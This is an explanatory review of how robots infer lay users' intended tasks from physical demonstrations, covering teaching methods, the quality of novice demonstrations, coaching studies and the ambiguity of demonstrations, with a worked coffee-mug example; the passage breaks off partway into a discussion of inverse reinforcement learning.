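# How robots infer what lay users intend from a few physical demonstrations

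## Teaching a robot by showing it

Learning from demonstration means teaching a robot a task by showing it examples instead of writing a program. In its most direct form, a person guides a robot arm through the task by hand a few times while it records. Software then turns the recordings into behaviour that the arm can produce on its own. Chernova and Thomaz (2014), in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, list about ten names for the method, including programming by demonstration, imitation learning and behavioral cloning, and note that authors use them inconsistently.

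The usual alternative to demonstration is to have an engineer specify the movements. Motion-planning software saves some of that work by finding a path, but someone must still give it the goal and the points to pass through, and do so again when the surroundings change. *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues, 2020) recommends demonstration for behaviour that someone can show but nobody can easily script or write down as a quantity to maximize.

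The teacher is often a lay user, a person who knows the task but has no training in robotics or machine learning. Chernova and Thomaz explain why by comparing two household machines. A robot vacuum cleaner needs a flat floor and one button marked Clean. A robot that tidies the kitchen could not work that way, because every household has its own layout and rules, such as never putting the red-handled knife in the dishwasher. A manufacturer cannot know such rules, and the owner, who does, will probably not learn to program in order to pass them on.

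Owners also have limited patience, so the aim is for the robot to learn from a handful of demonstrations. *ATG-MoE* (2026), a paper on robotic assembly, lists the ability to learn from little data among the main attractions of teaching by demonstration. But Ravichandar and colleagues point out that systems that go straight from camera images to movements need a great deal of data.

A robot taught from a few demonstrations will spend nearly all its time in situations nobody showed it, so it must generalize, which means doing the right thing in those situations too. *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a robot that learns to move a chess queen forward. The teacher demonstrates the move several times, starting with the hand in a different place each time. From the recordings, the robot works out that only the part of the motion defined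 relative to three chess pieces matters. It can then make the move when the queen starts somewhere else, whereas a robot that had only memorized the hand's path would miss the queen.

### Three ways of showing

In kinesthetic teaching, the user demonstrates a task by moving the robot's own arm through it. In teleoperation, or remote control, the user drives the robot with a joystick, virtual-reality controller or similar device. In passive observation, the user does the task with their own body while cameras or worn sensors record the movements. Both *ATG-MoE* and *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026), a paper on learning from video, still use this division.

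Having the robot watch a person is the easiest method for the teacher but the hardest for the software, because human and robot arms differ in size, joints and reach. Working out which robot movement should count as equivalent to a given human movement is called the correspondence problem. Calinon and Billard (2007), in *What is the Teacher's Role in Robot Programming by Demonstration?*, encountered it when teaching a small humanoid robot, the HOAP-3, to pick up a large foam die between its hands. For the first demonstration, the teacher wore eight motion sensors and performed the whole task. The robot reproduced the teacher's joint angles fairly closely, but because it was smaller than the teacher, its hands came in too close together and knocked the die over. The teacher then held the robot's arms and corrected the movement during further attempts, and by the sixth the robot lifted the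 die properly.

Kinesthetic teaching largely avoids this problem because the robot's own body performs whatever the user shows. It also requires little training. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), most participants preferred it for teaching an arm a specific task, though most would have chosen remote control for collecting data on a large scale.

### What the arm records

The robot stores a demonstration as a table of numbers, with one row for each moment. Sensors in the joints measure the angles. On most arms, the table also shows whether the gripper, the robot's hand, is open or closed. Object positions need another source, usually a camera. Calinon and Billard's robot measured its joint angles 1,000 times a second, and the software then reduced each recording to 100 points. Two webcams in the robot's head tracked the objects by colour. If that didn't work, the teacher could put the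 robot's palm around an object so that the robot could register its position by touch.

In a more recent example, *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm delivers a mug of coffee across a table that also holds a laptop, with a person nearby. Each row of data has 19 numbers, which give the position and rotation of the arm's tip, the table, the laptop and the person. Roboticists call such a row the state. It gives a fairly complete account of where everything was, but not of why the user moved the mug as they did.

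### A path, a rule or a score

The simplest thing software can extract from these tables is a trajectory, a sequence of states in time order. The mug's trajectory is the path it took through the air, together with its tilt and timing. A robot can replay a trajectory exactly, or average several and track how much they differ at each point. Calinon and Billard do the latter, on the grounds that some moments need more precision than others. For example, dropping sugar into a tiny coffee cup allows less variation than dropping a bouillon cube into a large pan.

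A policy is a rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Part of one might be "When the mug is nearer than 20 cm to the laptop, move it sideways." The choice of inputs makes a large practical difference. Ravichandar and colleagues describe policies whose main input is the time since the movement began. These continue unchanged if someone bumps the arm or moves the laptop, whereas a policy that takes the current state as input can react.

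The third possibility is a reward function, a score over behaviours that represents what the user cares about. The robot does not copy the user's movement at all in this case. It infers the score from the demonstrations and then searches for whatever movement scores highest in the scene in front of it. Researchers usually build the score from features, which are measurable aspects of the task, such as the horizontal distance from the gripper to the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the common linear form:

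$$R_w(\xi) = \sum_{t} w^\top \phi(s^t)$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, $s^t$ is the state at moment $t$, $\phi$ lists the feature values in that state, and $w$ lists the weights, one per feature. The formula multiplies each feature value by its weight, adds up the results at each moment, and then adds the totals for all the moments.

Suppose there are two features, distance to the laptop in metres, with a weight of 1, and uprightness, with a weight of 2. Uprightness is 1 for a level mug and 0.5 for a mug tilted by 60 degrees. The example uses three moments from each of three invented routes.

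| Route | Distance to laptop | Uprightness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round the laptop, level | 0.35, 0.25, 0.35 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.95 + 6 = 6.95 |
| Over the laptop, level | 0.30, 0, 0.30 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 + 6 = 6.60 |
| Round the laptop, tilted halfway | 0.35, 0.25, 0.35 | 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.95 + 5 = 5.95 |

The level route round the laptop scores best, and tilting the mug scores worse than crossing the laptop. Cutting the weight on uprightness to 0.5 changes the scores to 2.45, 2.10 and 2.20, so a robot that had to choose between the last two would now tilt the mug. The features are the same in both cases, but the weights differ, and the robot has to infer the weights from the user.

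(Ravichandar and colleagues add plans to the list, meaning ordered sequences of subtasks of the kind needed to pack a lunch.)

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) argue for inferring a score, or reward, because it captures the reason for the actions and can carry over to new situations. A policy, they say, learns which actions go with which situations, but not why, so it works only in situations like those in training. This seems right if the score contains the right features, but Bobu and colleagues stress that even experts find these hard to list. Ravichandar and colleagues add that reward learning can be sensitive to poor demonstrations. Which of the three a designer should choose depends a good deal on the task.

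### From playback to "what to imitate"

Teaching robots by demonstration began in factories. According to Billard and colleagues, manufacturers took an interest at the start of the 1980s because programming robots by hand was tedious and expensive. An operator drove the arm through the job by remote control while the system recorded the positions and forces. The system then divided the recording into key points and moved the arm from one to the next. To allow for shaky hands and noisy sensors, researchers converted the recordings into if-then rules built on relations such as "in contact" or "close-to". An engineer had to set the distance that counted as "close-to" in advance.

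Playback suits an assembly line where every part arrives in the same place. It is of little use elsewhere, so the field gradually moved from copying a movement to generalizing across several demonstrations of it. Some early systems prompted the teacher for more information when they could not determine what to do in a new situation. Later ones relied increasingly on machine learning. Robots also became easier to teach over the same period, as teachers began guiding the arm by hand as well as using the older remote controls.

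A robot that generalizes from a demonstration, instead of playing it back, needs a way to decide what to copy. In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn treat this as a question of what it means for two behaviours to match. Suppose someone unwraps a container, without tearing the paper, to get at the chocolate inside. An imitator might have to unwrap a similar container just as carefully, or it might only have to get it open. They answer that behaviours can match in their actions, in the states those actions bring about, or in their goals, depending on how the observer measures error. A measure that ignores states rewards making the same movements, while one that ignores actions rewards reaching the same states by any means. If the second measure considers only the last state, then only the end result counts.

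The behaviour alone does not determine which measure of successful imitation is correct. "What to imitate" became a standard question in the field, alongside how, when and whom to imitate. The introduction to *What to imitate?* (2009), one part of a book on imitation in robots, humans and animals, places it among the "big five" problems in the study of social learning. Billard and colleagues treat a measure of successful imitation as a way to quantify what the user intended.

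### A mug, a laptop and a seated person

Coffee tasks are common in this research. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a robot arm brings a mug down from a cabinet to a table while a person sits nearby. Bobu and colleagues want the cup kept away from a laptop. Hwang and colleagues include both the laptop and the person, and Merker and colleagues add an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen that are irrelevant to the task. The example below combines these scenes and uses invented measurements.

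A full mug stands at the left end of a table, a coaster lies at the right end, and an open laptop sits between them. A person sits on the far side of the table, a little to the right of the laptop. From the near side, the user takes hold of the robot's arm and guides the mug round the near side of the laptop to the coaster. The user does this three times, and nothing else on the table moves in between. The mug stays level throughout. Its closest horizontal distance to the laptop is 24, 26 and 25 cm over the three passes. Its closest distance to the person is 45, 70 and 58 cm, because the user is mostly watching the laptop and swings in towards the coaster a little differently each time.

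The intended task is what the user wants done across all the scenes the robot will meet, including those never shown. In this household the mug, the coaster and the laptop may be anywhere within the arm's reach, and people may sit anywhere at the table. In every such scene the user wants the robot to:

- carry the full mug from where it stands to the coaster and set it down there;
- keep the mug upright all the way, so that nothing spills;
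- keep the mug at least 20 cm from the laptop, measured horizontally, and therefore never above it;
- keep the mug at least 40 cm from every person, measured the same way;
- leave the mug where it is if no route meets these conditions.

The user has no other preferences. The arm may pass the laptop on either side, high or low, in a straight line or a curve. The colour of the mug does not matter, nor does an apple on the table, as long as the arm does not hit it. Another user might well want something else. Hwang and colleagues give their mug task five features: the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. A user can want each feature high, want it low or not care, and they count 242 different preferences.

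The learned task is what the robot will do across those same scenes after training. This definition concerns behaviour, so it applies whether the robot has stored a path, a rule or a score. The crudest learner replays the second pass exactly. If the table is as it was during teaching, its learned task matches the intended task on every point in the list. But if someone moves the laptop 30 cm towards the near edge, the robot carries a full mug of coffee over the front of it, because the old path cleared the laptop by only 26 cm. The three demonstrations contained no mistake, but they fit many tasks besides the intended one.

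## What lay users' demonstrations look like

People who are new to robots rarely produce recordings as clean as the three passes with the coffee mug. A robot that treats every recorded movement as intended will learn their slips along with the task.

Lay users' demonstrations tend to have one or more of four defects. Motor error means that the arm records a different movement from the one the user was trying to make, as when a mug tips because a wrist joint is stiff. Inconsistency means that the user responds differently to the same situation from one repeat to the next. Poor coverage means that the demonstrations come from only a small part of the space where the robot has to work. Badly chosen subtasks occur in longer jobs, when the user has to divide the work and some of the pieces are useless in other jobs.

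### Slips of the hand

The amount of motor error in a recording depends partly on the teaching device. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared kinesthetic teaching, in which the user guides the arm by hand, with teaching by game controller and by sensor-tracked hand gestures. The eight participants were aged 24 to 40, and five had never guided a robot arm by hand. Each used all three methods to teach an arm to drop a peg into a bowl, touch a measuring point with a probe, and wrap a cable twice round a fixture. Each task had two or three layouts, which made 168 demonstrations. The robot replayed nearly all of them at least three times, in the layout where the user had recorded them.

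| Successful replays and average length of demonstration | Peg | Probe | Cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinesthetic teaching | 88.0%, 17 s | 83.0%, 20 s | 58.1%, 24 s |
| Game controller | 99.2%, 26 s | 80.3%, 39 s | 53.1%, 65 s |
| Hand gestures | 92.7%, 38 s | 72.2%, 42 s | 48.8%, 75 s |

The gap between 83% and 80% on the probe is too small to rely on with so few participants, but the differences in time are much larger. Controller users had to break each movement into separate shifts and turns, and gesture users struggled most when they had to turn the gripper precisely.

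Many of these recordings failed even when replayed in the scene where they were made, which requires no generalization. Vanc and colleagues attribute most failures to handling problems, such as a slipping grasp or a probe slightly off its target, rather than to users misunderstanding the task.

A robot that learns a policy from such recordings cannot easily tell which parts were slips. According to *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), training treats exploratory wobbles and pointless small adjustments as correct actions. *TacMind* (2026), a paper on robots with a sense of touch, points out that detours also do harm, because small errors build up over the extra steps. Users may also rely on something the robot cannot sense. In an example from *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the user decides when to close the gripper by looking from the side, but the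 only camera has a blocked view from the front, so in the data the gripper seems to close for no reason.

Some of the error in lay users' demonstrations comes from the limits of the human arm. In *Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations*, Mészáros, Franzese and Kober (2022) asked ten non-experts aged 23 to 28 to teach a robot to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere in four seconds or less, without stopping to grasp it. Even when they tried to demonstrate quickly, they generally needed more than five seconds. Once they could speed up and adjust the motion with a gamepad, nine of the ten met the target. A robot trained only on the original demonstrations would have learned the slow pace as part of the task.

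Unlike Vanc and colleagues, *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) trained policies on the demonstrations it collected. One person demonstrated three tasks using three devices: the arm itself, moved by hand (kinesthetic teaching), a virtual-reality controller, and a SpaceMouse, a knob that the user pushes and twists. This person had practised equally with each device and gave 100 demonstrations per device for each task. Kinesthetic data produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass. It did worse for pressing a sanitizer pump, because the arm recorded where the user moved it but not how hard they pushed. On the drawer and the glass, mixing kinesthetic and virtual-reality recordings raised success by 20% on average over either kind alone.

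The 12 people in the accompanying user study all studied computer science or engineering, and half of them called themselves experts. The researchers left the other half's recordings out of their analysis of data quality because they found them too noisy and too different from one person to the next. The comparison is therefore a good guide to which device suits practised users, but a much weaker one for beginners.

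### Whole movements or keyframes

Moving a seven-jointed arm smoothly from start to finish is hard. An alternative is to record only keyframes, a few poses that software joins into a movement. *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching* (Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues, 2012) tested both methods on a humanoid robot with 34 Georgia Tech students who had no background in robotics or machine learning. Every student used each method to teach one practical skill, such as closing a box's lid without shifting the box, and one gesture, such as a salute.

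Sixteen students fully succeeded at the practical skill with whole trajectories, but only nine did with keyframes. With keyframes, people often steered the arm round an obstacle but forgot to record the poses that avoided it, so the robot hit the obstacle when it moved between the recorded poses. They also tended to practise less with keyframes, where 17 practice sessions were minimal, compared with 4 for trajectories. For gestures, two animation experts rated the keyframe versions higher on average, though the difference was significant on only one of three scales.

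Keyframes are easy to edit afterwards, and 22 of the students tried this. Ten succeeded when they started from their own keyframes, and 14 when they started from a slightly faulty version that the researchers supplied. They always edited the supplied version last, so they had more practice by then. Akgun and colleagues used a single goal position for each skill, so their results are about reproducing a skill, not generalizing it. The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 recorded whole movements, so they do not show whether keyframes would do better today.

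### Doing it the same way twice

A policy is harder to learn when similar situations go with different actions. Suppose the user takes the mug to the left of the laptop on one pass and to the right on the next. Either route is fine, but a simple learner that averages them will send the mug over the middle. *How to Train Your Robots?* uses a measure of this called action variance:

$$\text{ActionVariance}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\Big(a - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(\hat s,\hat a)\in NN(s,D,K)}\hat a\Big)^2$$

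Here $D$ is the set of all recorded moments, each with a state $s$ and an action $a$. For each moment, the software finds the $K$ most similar states ($NN$ stands for nearest neighbours), averages the actions the user took in them, and squares the difference between that average and $a$. It averages these squares over all moments. If the arm reaches the same spot in three passes and the user moves it 2 cm sideways each time, the variance there is 0. If the user moves it 0, 2 and 4 cm, the average is also 2 cm, but the variance is about 2.7 square centimetres.

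Demonstrations with low variance can still be poor data, because a user can make the same mistake every time, and the robot learns little more from three identical passes than from one. *How to Train Your Robots?* therefore also measures how varied the states are, and associates both low variance and varied states with good data. Ideally, a user would demonstrate varied situations and respond consistently to each one.

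*What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, October 2026) had 18 novices, in three groups of six, and 4 experts steer a simulated robot hand with their own hand movements. Each person tried to put a mug in a box 100 times. Novices who saw the robot hand as it really looks succeeded in 53% of trials, and experts in 90%. To measure how much each person's successful trials varied, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the jerkiness of the wrist's path by its mean. The result was 0.35 for those novices and 0.24 for the experts. The researchers ran no significance tests on these figures because the groups were small and individuals varied a lot.

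Yamaguchi and colleagues then trained policies on 100 demonstrations from each group, using only those that had put the mug in the box. With a three-dimensional scan of the scene as input, the policy trained on expert data finished 62% of its attempts within 400 time steps, compared with 46% to 54% for policies trained on novice data. Discarding failed demonstrations therefore did not eliminate the difference.

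The other novices saw the robot hand as a set of dots. One group, for whom the dots on the thumb and index finger stood out, succeeded in 74% of trials and moved more consistently on most measures. Yet the policy trained on their data was the weakest of the three novice policies when it used the scan. When the policies instead used the positions of the dots and two points on the mug, theirs was the strongest at 400 steps, though only by one percentage point. Demonstrations that look consistent to the user may be inconsistent in the data the robot observes.

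A robot in a home would need a quick way to judge the demonstrations it receives. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that simple measures such as path length and jerkiness track quality in some tasks but not in others. A score based on the frequencies in the movement did better. Policies trained on demonstrations filtered by this score outperformed those trained on the unfiltered mixture, including on a dataset from laypeople. Users' ratings of their own demonstrations are not very reliable. In *RoboCrowd* (2024), which collected demonstrations from volunteers, the volunteers' ratings correlated only loosely with annotators' grades.

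### What practice changes

A more direct test of a demonstration is to train the robot on it and see whether the robot can do the task. In *Quantifying Demonstration Quality for Robot Learning and Generalization*, Sakr, Li and colleagues (2022) had 27 people guide the arm of a PR2 research robot to buttons on two faces of a box. One face was easy to reach, but to reach the other they had to move the arm around the box. In each session they demonstrated nine buttons per face three times, without any instruction. The researchers trained a model on each set of nine demonstrations, then computed whether it could reach, without a collision, those nine buttons and 49 target points spread over the same face. The two success rates had a correlation of 0.85, so a model that failed on the buttons it was trained on usually failed on new targets too.

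All 27 participants gave demonstrations in two sessions on different days. Twelve participants' first-session demonstrations produced models that succeeded more than 80% of the time on both faces. For the other 15, success on the nine buttons rose from 60% in the first session to 86% in the second, and success on the new targets rose from 61% to 76%. Some of this improvement may be a statistical artefact, because the researchers had picked out these 15 for their low scores, and unusually low scores tend to rise on a second measurement. Experience with robots was a weak predictor of early success, reported by six of the first 12 and four of the other 15. Sakr and colleagues suggest leaving everyone's first demonstrations out of the training data.

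Practice over a longer period had a similar effect in a University of Waterloo study. In each of five sessions, 28 students taught the humanoid robot Pepper four cleaning tasks, with no coaching and no experimenter in the room. On average, their demonstrations cleaned 79% of the surface in the first session, 90% in the third and 91% in the fifth. Nine students did well from the start and 15 improved, but the other four cleaned no more than about two-thirds of the table on average in any session. These four seldom used both hands and almost never held the robot's upper arm. Pepper only appeared to learn, so the figures describe the students' demonstrations, not anything the robot learned.

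### Where to demonstrate, and in what pieces

In both experiments, the researchers decided what people would demonstrate, but a user at home has to decide that too. In *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?*, Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 24 novices to steer a robot arm through a flat maze with a joystick, to teach it to get through from anywhere in a starting zone. Before any coaching, 19 of them spread their demonstrations over a grid that included the corners. They generally gave more demonstrations than the robot needed, whereas earlier work by Sena and Howard had found that most people gave too few.

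Good coverage was probably easier here than it would be in a kitchen, because participants could see the starting zone through a headset and knew what to vary. Nothing in the coffee task would prompt the user to move the laptop, coaster and chair between demonstrations. If the user leaves them in place, the robot has no evidence about other arrangements and may fail in them.

Users also need to divide longer tasks into reusable subtasks. Setting a table, for example, repeats the same few actions for each guest. If a user records "set the table for two" as a single subtask, the robot can't reuse it for a third guest, but separate recordings for placing a plate and a fork would work for any number of guests. *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability* (Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work finding that untrained people mostly do not divide tasks this way.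 In that work, only a video showing how to divide the specific task helped.

Moorman and colleagues tested whether seeing an expert's solution to one task helps people teach a robot a different one. Over three hours, 28 participants with an average age of 23 taught a robot arm to pack boxes, set a table, mix soil and dispense medicine, in varying orders. After each task, they watched a video of an expert's solution to it, then started the next task without having seen a solution. Over successive tasks, they recorded more reusable subtasks and fewer redundant ones, and took less time. Everyone watched the videos, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of practice. Participants also never saw the robot carry out what they had taught it.

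### Who the novices were

Most participants in these experiments were young, and many were students. Akgun and colleagues recruited at a technical university, nobody in the Waterloo experiment was over 31, and the average age in both of Sakr's studies was under 25. The study by Yamaguchi and colleagues is a partial exception, since they found their novices through social media and a recruitment service.

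Many of these participants are lay users, but error rates would probably be higher in the households that Chernova and Thomaz had in mind. An older person with a weak grip may find a heavy arm much harder to guide, and someone who has never played a video game may struggle with a game controller.

### Coaching the teacher

After the uncoached round of their maze experiment, Sakr and colleagues gave participants an augmented-reality headset that showed them where to demonstrate next. The software picked the place by information entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

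$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p = \alpha\, d_{\text{goal}} + \beta\, n_{\text{collision}} + \gamma\, n_{\text{outside}}$$

After each demonstration, the software retrains the robot's model and computes a path from each of 56 points in the starting zone. The distance by which a path misses the goal is $d_{\text{goal}}$, and $n_{\text{collision}}$ and $n_{\text{outside}}$ are the numbers of samples along it that hit an obstacle or leave the maze. The software divides each of these by its largest value, weights them by $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and adds them up to get an entropy for each point. Half the participants saw the entropies as a heat map, and half saw only the point with the highest entropy. They then demonstrated from that point.

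In the formula, $p$ is a score for how badly a path fails, although it is called a probability. With invented weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a path that misses the goal by a tenth of the worst distance, with no other fault, has $p = 0.05$ and contributes 0.15 to the entropy, using natural logarithms. A path with half the worst distance and half the worst number of collisions has $p = 0.4$ and contributes 0.37, so the user should demonstrate there next. But a path that is worst on all three counts has $p = 1$ and contributes nothing. Because $-p \log p$ peaks at about $p = 0.37$ and then falls, the rule directs users to the worst places only if the weights keep the scores below that value.

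Participants had three rounds of this coaching and then taught without it. The typical number of demonstrations fell from six or seven to four, mostly at the corners of the zone, while the share of the zone from which the robot succeeded stayed about the same. Efficiency, which is that share divided by the number of demonstrations, rose by 140% in the heat-map group and 164% in the other group. People had mainly learned when to stop. On a new task, the gains over the first round were 146% and 198%, but this task was the same maze in reverse with a smaller zone and may have been easier. The study had no uncoached group for comparison. Despite the gains in efficiency, eight of the 24 participants felt that they had taught worse after the training.

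*Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) included control groups. Machine teaching starts with a known target and finds the examples that would best teach it to a given learner. Thirty-two novices taught a simulated arm, and another 32 taught a small desktop robot. After each action, the coached participants saw an arrow for the ideal action beside an arrow for their own. The software chose the positions to demonstrate from, so participants were coached in how to move but not in which positions to cover.

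Zhu and colleagues measured error as the distance between the numbers that defined the robot's learned skill and the correct ones. Over eight coached rounds, error fell by 69.40% in simulation and 88.26% on the real robot, and they report the average, 78.83%, as their main result. The arrows were still displayed in the last of those rounds, and without them the improvement in simulation was 51.47%. For a skill the coaching had not covered, such as moving to a line instead of a point, error fell by 50.03% in simulation and 77.34% on the real robot, an average of 63.69%. The control groups made no comparable gains.

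These results suggest that learning transfers somewhat to closely related skills. Moorman and colleagues found transfer between much less similar jobs, but they had no control group. It is less clear whether the effects of coaching last, because neither Zhu and colleagues nor Sakr and colleagues, in the maze experiment, report retesting people after a delay. The evidence for lasting improvement comes from the button-pressing and cleaning experiments, where people improved over several days through practice alone.

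Both kinds of coaching software also need the task specified in advance. Scoring a path through the maze requires the goal and the obstacles, and drawing the ideal arrow requires the finished skill. A household robot that already had this information about the user's task would not need the demonstrations. Coaching is more plausible as preparation, with users practicing on tasks the manufacturer has fully specified before they move on to tasks that only they know.

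## Why the same demonstrations fit several intentions

Even a flawless demonstration can fit several tasks. Bensch and Hellström, in *On Ambiguity in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, give the example of a user who steers a robot across a room to a green ball and closes its gripper on it. The room contains balls and cubes, and the robot can distinguish red, blue and green. The user wants it to collect balls of any colour, but "collect green balls", "collect green things" and "collect anything" fit the demonstration just as well.

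Demonstrations are ambiguous when they fit two or more tasks that the teacher might have intended. Bensch and Hellström describe this ambiguity as a one-to-many mapping from a demonstration to possible intended behaviours, and they measure it by counting the candidates. For example, two shapes and three colours give six kinds of object. If the task is to collect one or more of these kinds, there are $2^6 - 1 = 63$ candidates. A demonstration of collecting green balls fits the 32 candidates that include green balls.

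If the user then picks up a red ball and a blue one, the count falls to 16 and then to 8. It stays at 8 however many more balls the user collects, because the remaining candidates all include every colour of ball and differ only in which cubes they include. Bensch and Hellström conclude from cases like this that a correct demonstration eliminates tasks too narrow to include it, but never tasks that are too broad.

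One remedy is to consider fewer candidates from the start. If the robot assumes that, for each attribute, a task either names one value, such as green, or ignores the attribute, there are only 12 candidates. The green ball leaves four of them: green balls, balls, green things and anything. Adding a red ball leaves only "balls" and "anything". In a larger example with four attributes and 144 kinds of object, the same assumption cuts the number of candidates from about $2 \times 10^{43}$ to 420. However, the robot can no longer learn a task such as "collect blue or green balls".

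### Noise, gaps and undecided users

Ambiguity differs from noise, such as a shaky hand or a blurred camera image, though the two are easy to confuse. Better sensors, steadier users and averaging over several demonstrations reduce noise, but they would not narrow down the 32 candidates left by the green ball. Bensch and Hellström point out that even a person with excellent eyesight could not be certain what the teacher meant.

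Missing coverage is more closely related to ambiguity, since candidate tasks often differ in what they require in scenes the user left out. But a gap in coverage does not always produce ambiguity. If the mug never started from the back corner of the table, the robot may be clumsy there, but every plausible candidate still requires it to carry the mug to the coaster. If a user could demonstrate every possible scene, ambiguity would be harmless, because the robot could copy the right demonstration without knowing the reason for it.

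The definition also assumes that the user has an intended task. Someone who has never considered whether a mug may pass over a closed laptop has no preference for the robot to discover. Asking might produce one, but the answer could depend on how the robot asks. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites research in which people assessed their own values differently when the questions came in a different order. It also cites an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after the researchers argued for one answer.

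### What a demonstration can leave open

The table gives six common kinds of ambiguity. Apart from the green ball and the cracker box, the examples are invented. A reference frame is the object or place relative to which a movement is recorded and reproduced.

| What is unclear | Demonstration | Two intentions that fit | Scene that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal or path | The user slides a plate round a candle to its place | Get the plate there by any route; follow this curve | The candle is gone |
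| Object | The user grips a green ball | Collect balls; collect green things | A red ball lies beside a green cube |
| Reference frame | The user lays a fork to the left of a plate | Put it beside the plate; put it at that spot on the table | Someone has moved the plate |
| Features | The user carries a mug past a laptop, low over the table | Stay away from the laptop; stay low | A vase blocks the low route |
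| Order of steps | The user sets down a mat, a plate on the mat, then a fork | Keep to this order; only the mat must precede the plate | The fork is nearest to hand |
| Incidental acts | The user moves a cracker box, then puts a bowl on the stove | Store the box and heat the bowl; just heat the bowl | The box is not in the way |

The last row comes from *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019). In its example, cameras record a person moving the cracker box into a storage area and then the bowl onto the stove. Neither the final scene nor the list of actions shows whether the person wanted the box in storage or moved it only because it was blocking the bowl.

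Huang and colleagues look for the answer in the path of the box. If the person only wanted to clear the way, the box should go about as far as that requires. If they wanted to store it, it should take an efficient route into storage. The software scores each possible purpose $g$ as follows:

$$P(\xi_{s\to q}\mid g) \propto \frac{\exp\big(-C(\xi_{s\to q}) - C(\xi^*_{q\to g})\big)}{\exp\big(-C(\xi^*_{s\to g})\big)}$$

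Here $\xi_{s\to q}$ is the path the box took from its start $s$ to its end $q$, and $C$ is the cost of a path. An asterisk marks the lowest-cost path the software can find. The score compares the cost of achieving the purpose by way of the observed path with the cost of achieving it directly, so detours lower the score.

For example, suppose the cost is the distance moved, in units of 10 cm, and the box moves 30 cm in a straight line, ending up inside the storage area and clear of the bowl. If the box had to move 30 cm to clear the bowl but only 20 cm to enter storage, clearing the way scores $e^{-3+3} = 1$ and storing the box scores $e^{-3+2} \approx 0.37$. The software then leaves the box out of the goal, provided it considered both purposes equally likely beforehand. If the box instead had to move 30 cm to enter storage but only 10 cm to clear the bowl, storing the box would score 1 and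 clearing the way about 0.14.

Huang and colleagues designed 24 cooking tasks in a mock-up kitchen to test the method, and recorded four videos of each. Every task involved cooking tomato soup or spam while a cracker box, a mustard bottle or a sugar box blocked one of the steps. The blocking object's new place was part of the goal in only some tasks. The method recovered the exact goal 47% of the time, compared with 26% for the best rival method and 29% for a version that did not account for whether an object was in the way. A method that treated everything true in the last frame as intended never recovered the exact goal, because many facts about the final scene were accidental.

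The shape of a movement can resolve some of the ambiguity that a list of actions leaves, but the method still missed the exact goal more than half the time. It also relies on people moving objects efficiently and trying to make their purpose clear. A lay user who pushed the box further than necessary, to be safe, would seem to be putting it away.

### Counting the candidates for the coffee task

Several kinds of ambiguity can occur together, as in the coffee task, where the user guided the mug round the near side of the laptop three times. Suppose the robot already knows the mug must reach the coaster and is considering five conditions on how it gets there. All five held throughout the three passes, but the user cares about only three of them.

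| Condition | First three passes | A new, different pass | Does the user require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mug stays upright | Holds | Holds | Yes |
| The mug stays at least 20 cm from the laptop | Holds | Holds | Yes |
| The mug stays at least 40 cm from any person | Holds | Holds | Yes |
| The mug passes on the near side of the laptop | Holds | Broken | No |
| The mug stays within 30 cm of the tabletop | Holds | Broken | No |

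A conjunctive rule is a list of conditions that must all hold. Each of the five conditions can be included or left out, so there are $2^5 = 32$ possible rules, and all of them fit the three demonstrations. If the user repeats the same movement thirty more times with everything in the same place, all 32 rules will still fit.

Now suppose the user puts the laptop near the front edge of the table and the person moves their chair well back. The user takes the mug round the far side of the laptop and lifts it high over a vase. This pass breaks the last two conditions, so the robot can discard every rule containing either one. That leaves $2^3 = 8$ rules, so one varied demonstration has removed 24 candidates, while thirty repeats removed none. Varying the demonstrations therefore helps more than repeating them, but only when the variation is in things that do not matter to the user, such as the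 height of the mug.

Each of the eight remaining rules includes some, all or none of the three conditions that the user does care about. One of them is the intended task. Another has no conditions, so it permits the robot to carry a tilted mug over the laptop. More correct demonstrations cannot eliminate this rule, for the same reason that collecting more balls never excluded the cubes. To eliminate it, the robot would need an example of what not to do, some other information from the user, or an assumption about how people behave. For instance, if the robot assumes that people avoid unnecessary effort, the detour round the laptop suggests that the user had a reason not to go over it.

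### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out a reward function from behaviour, suggests that a robot would need such assumptions however much behaviour it observed. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) consider a robot that already knows what someone would do in every situation, and knows that this policy is the best one for their reward function. Even then, a large set of reward functions would make the same policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy.

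Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the condition that a reward function has to meet. In a slightly rearranged form, it is:

$$(P_{\pi} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

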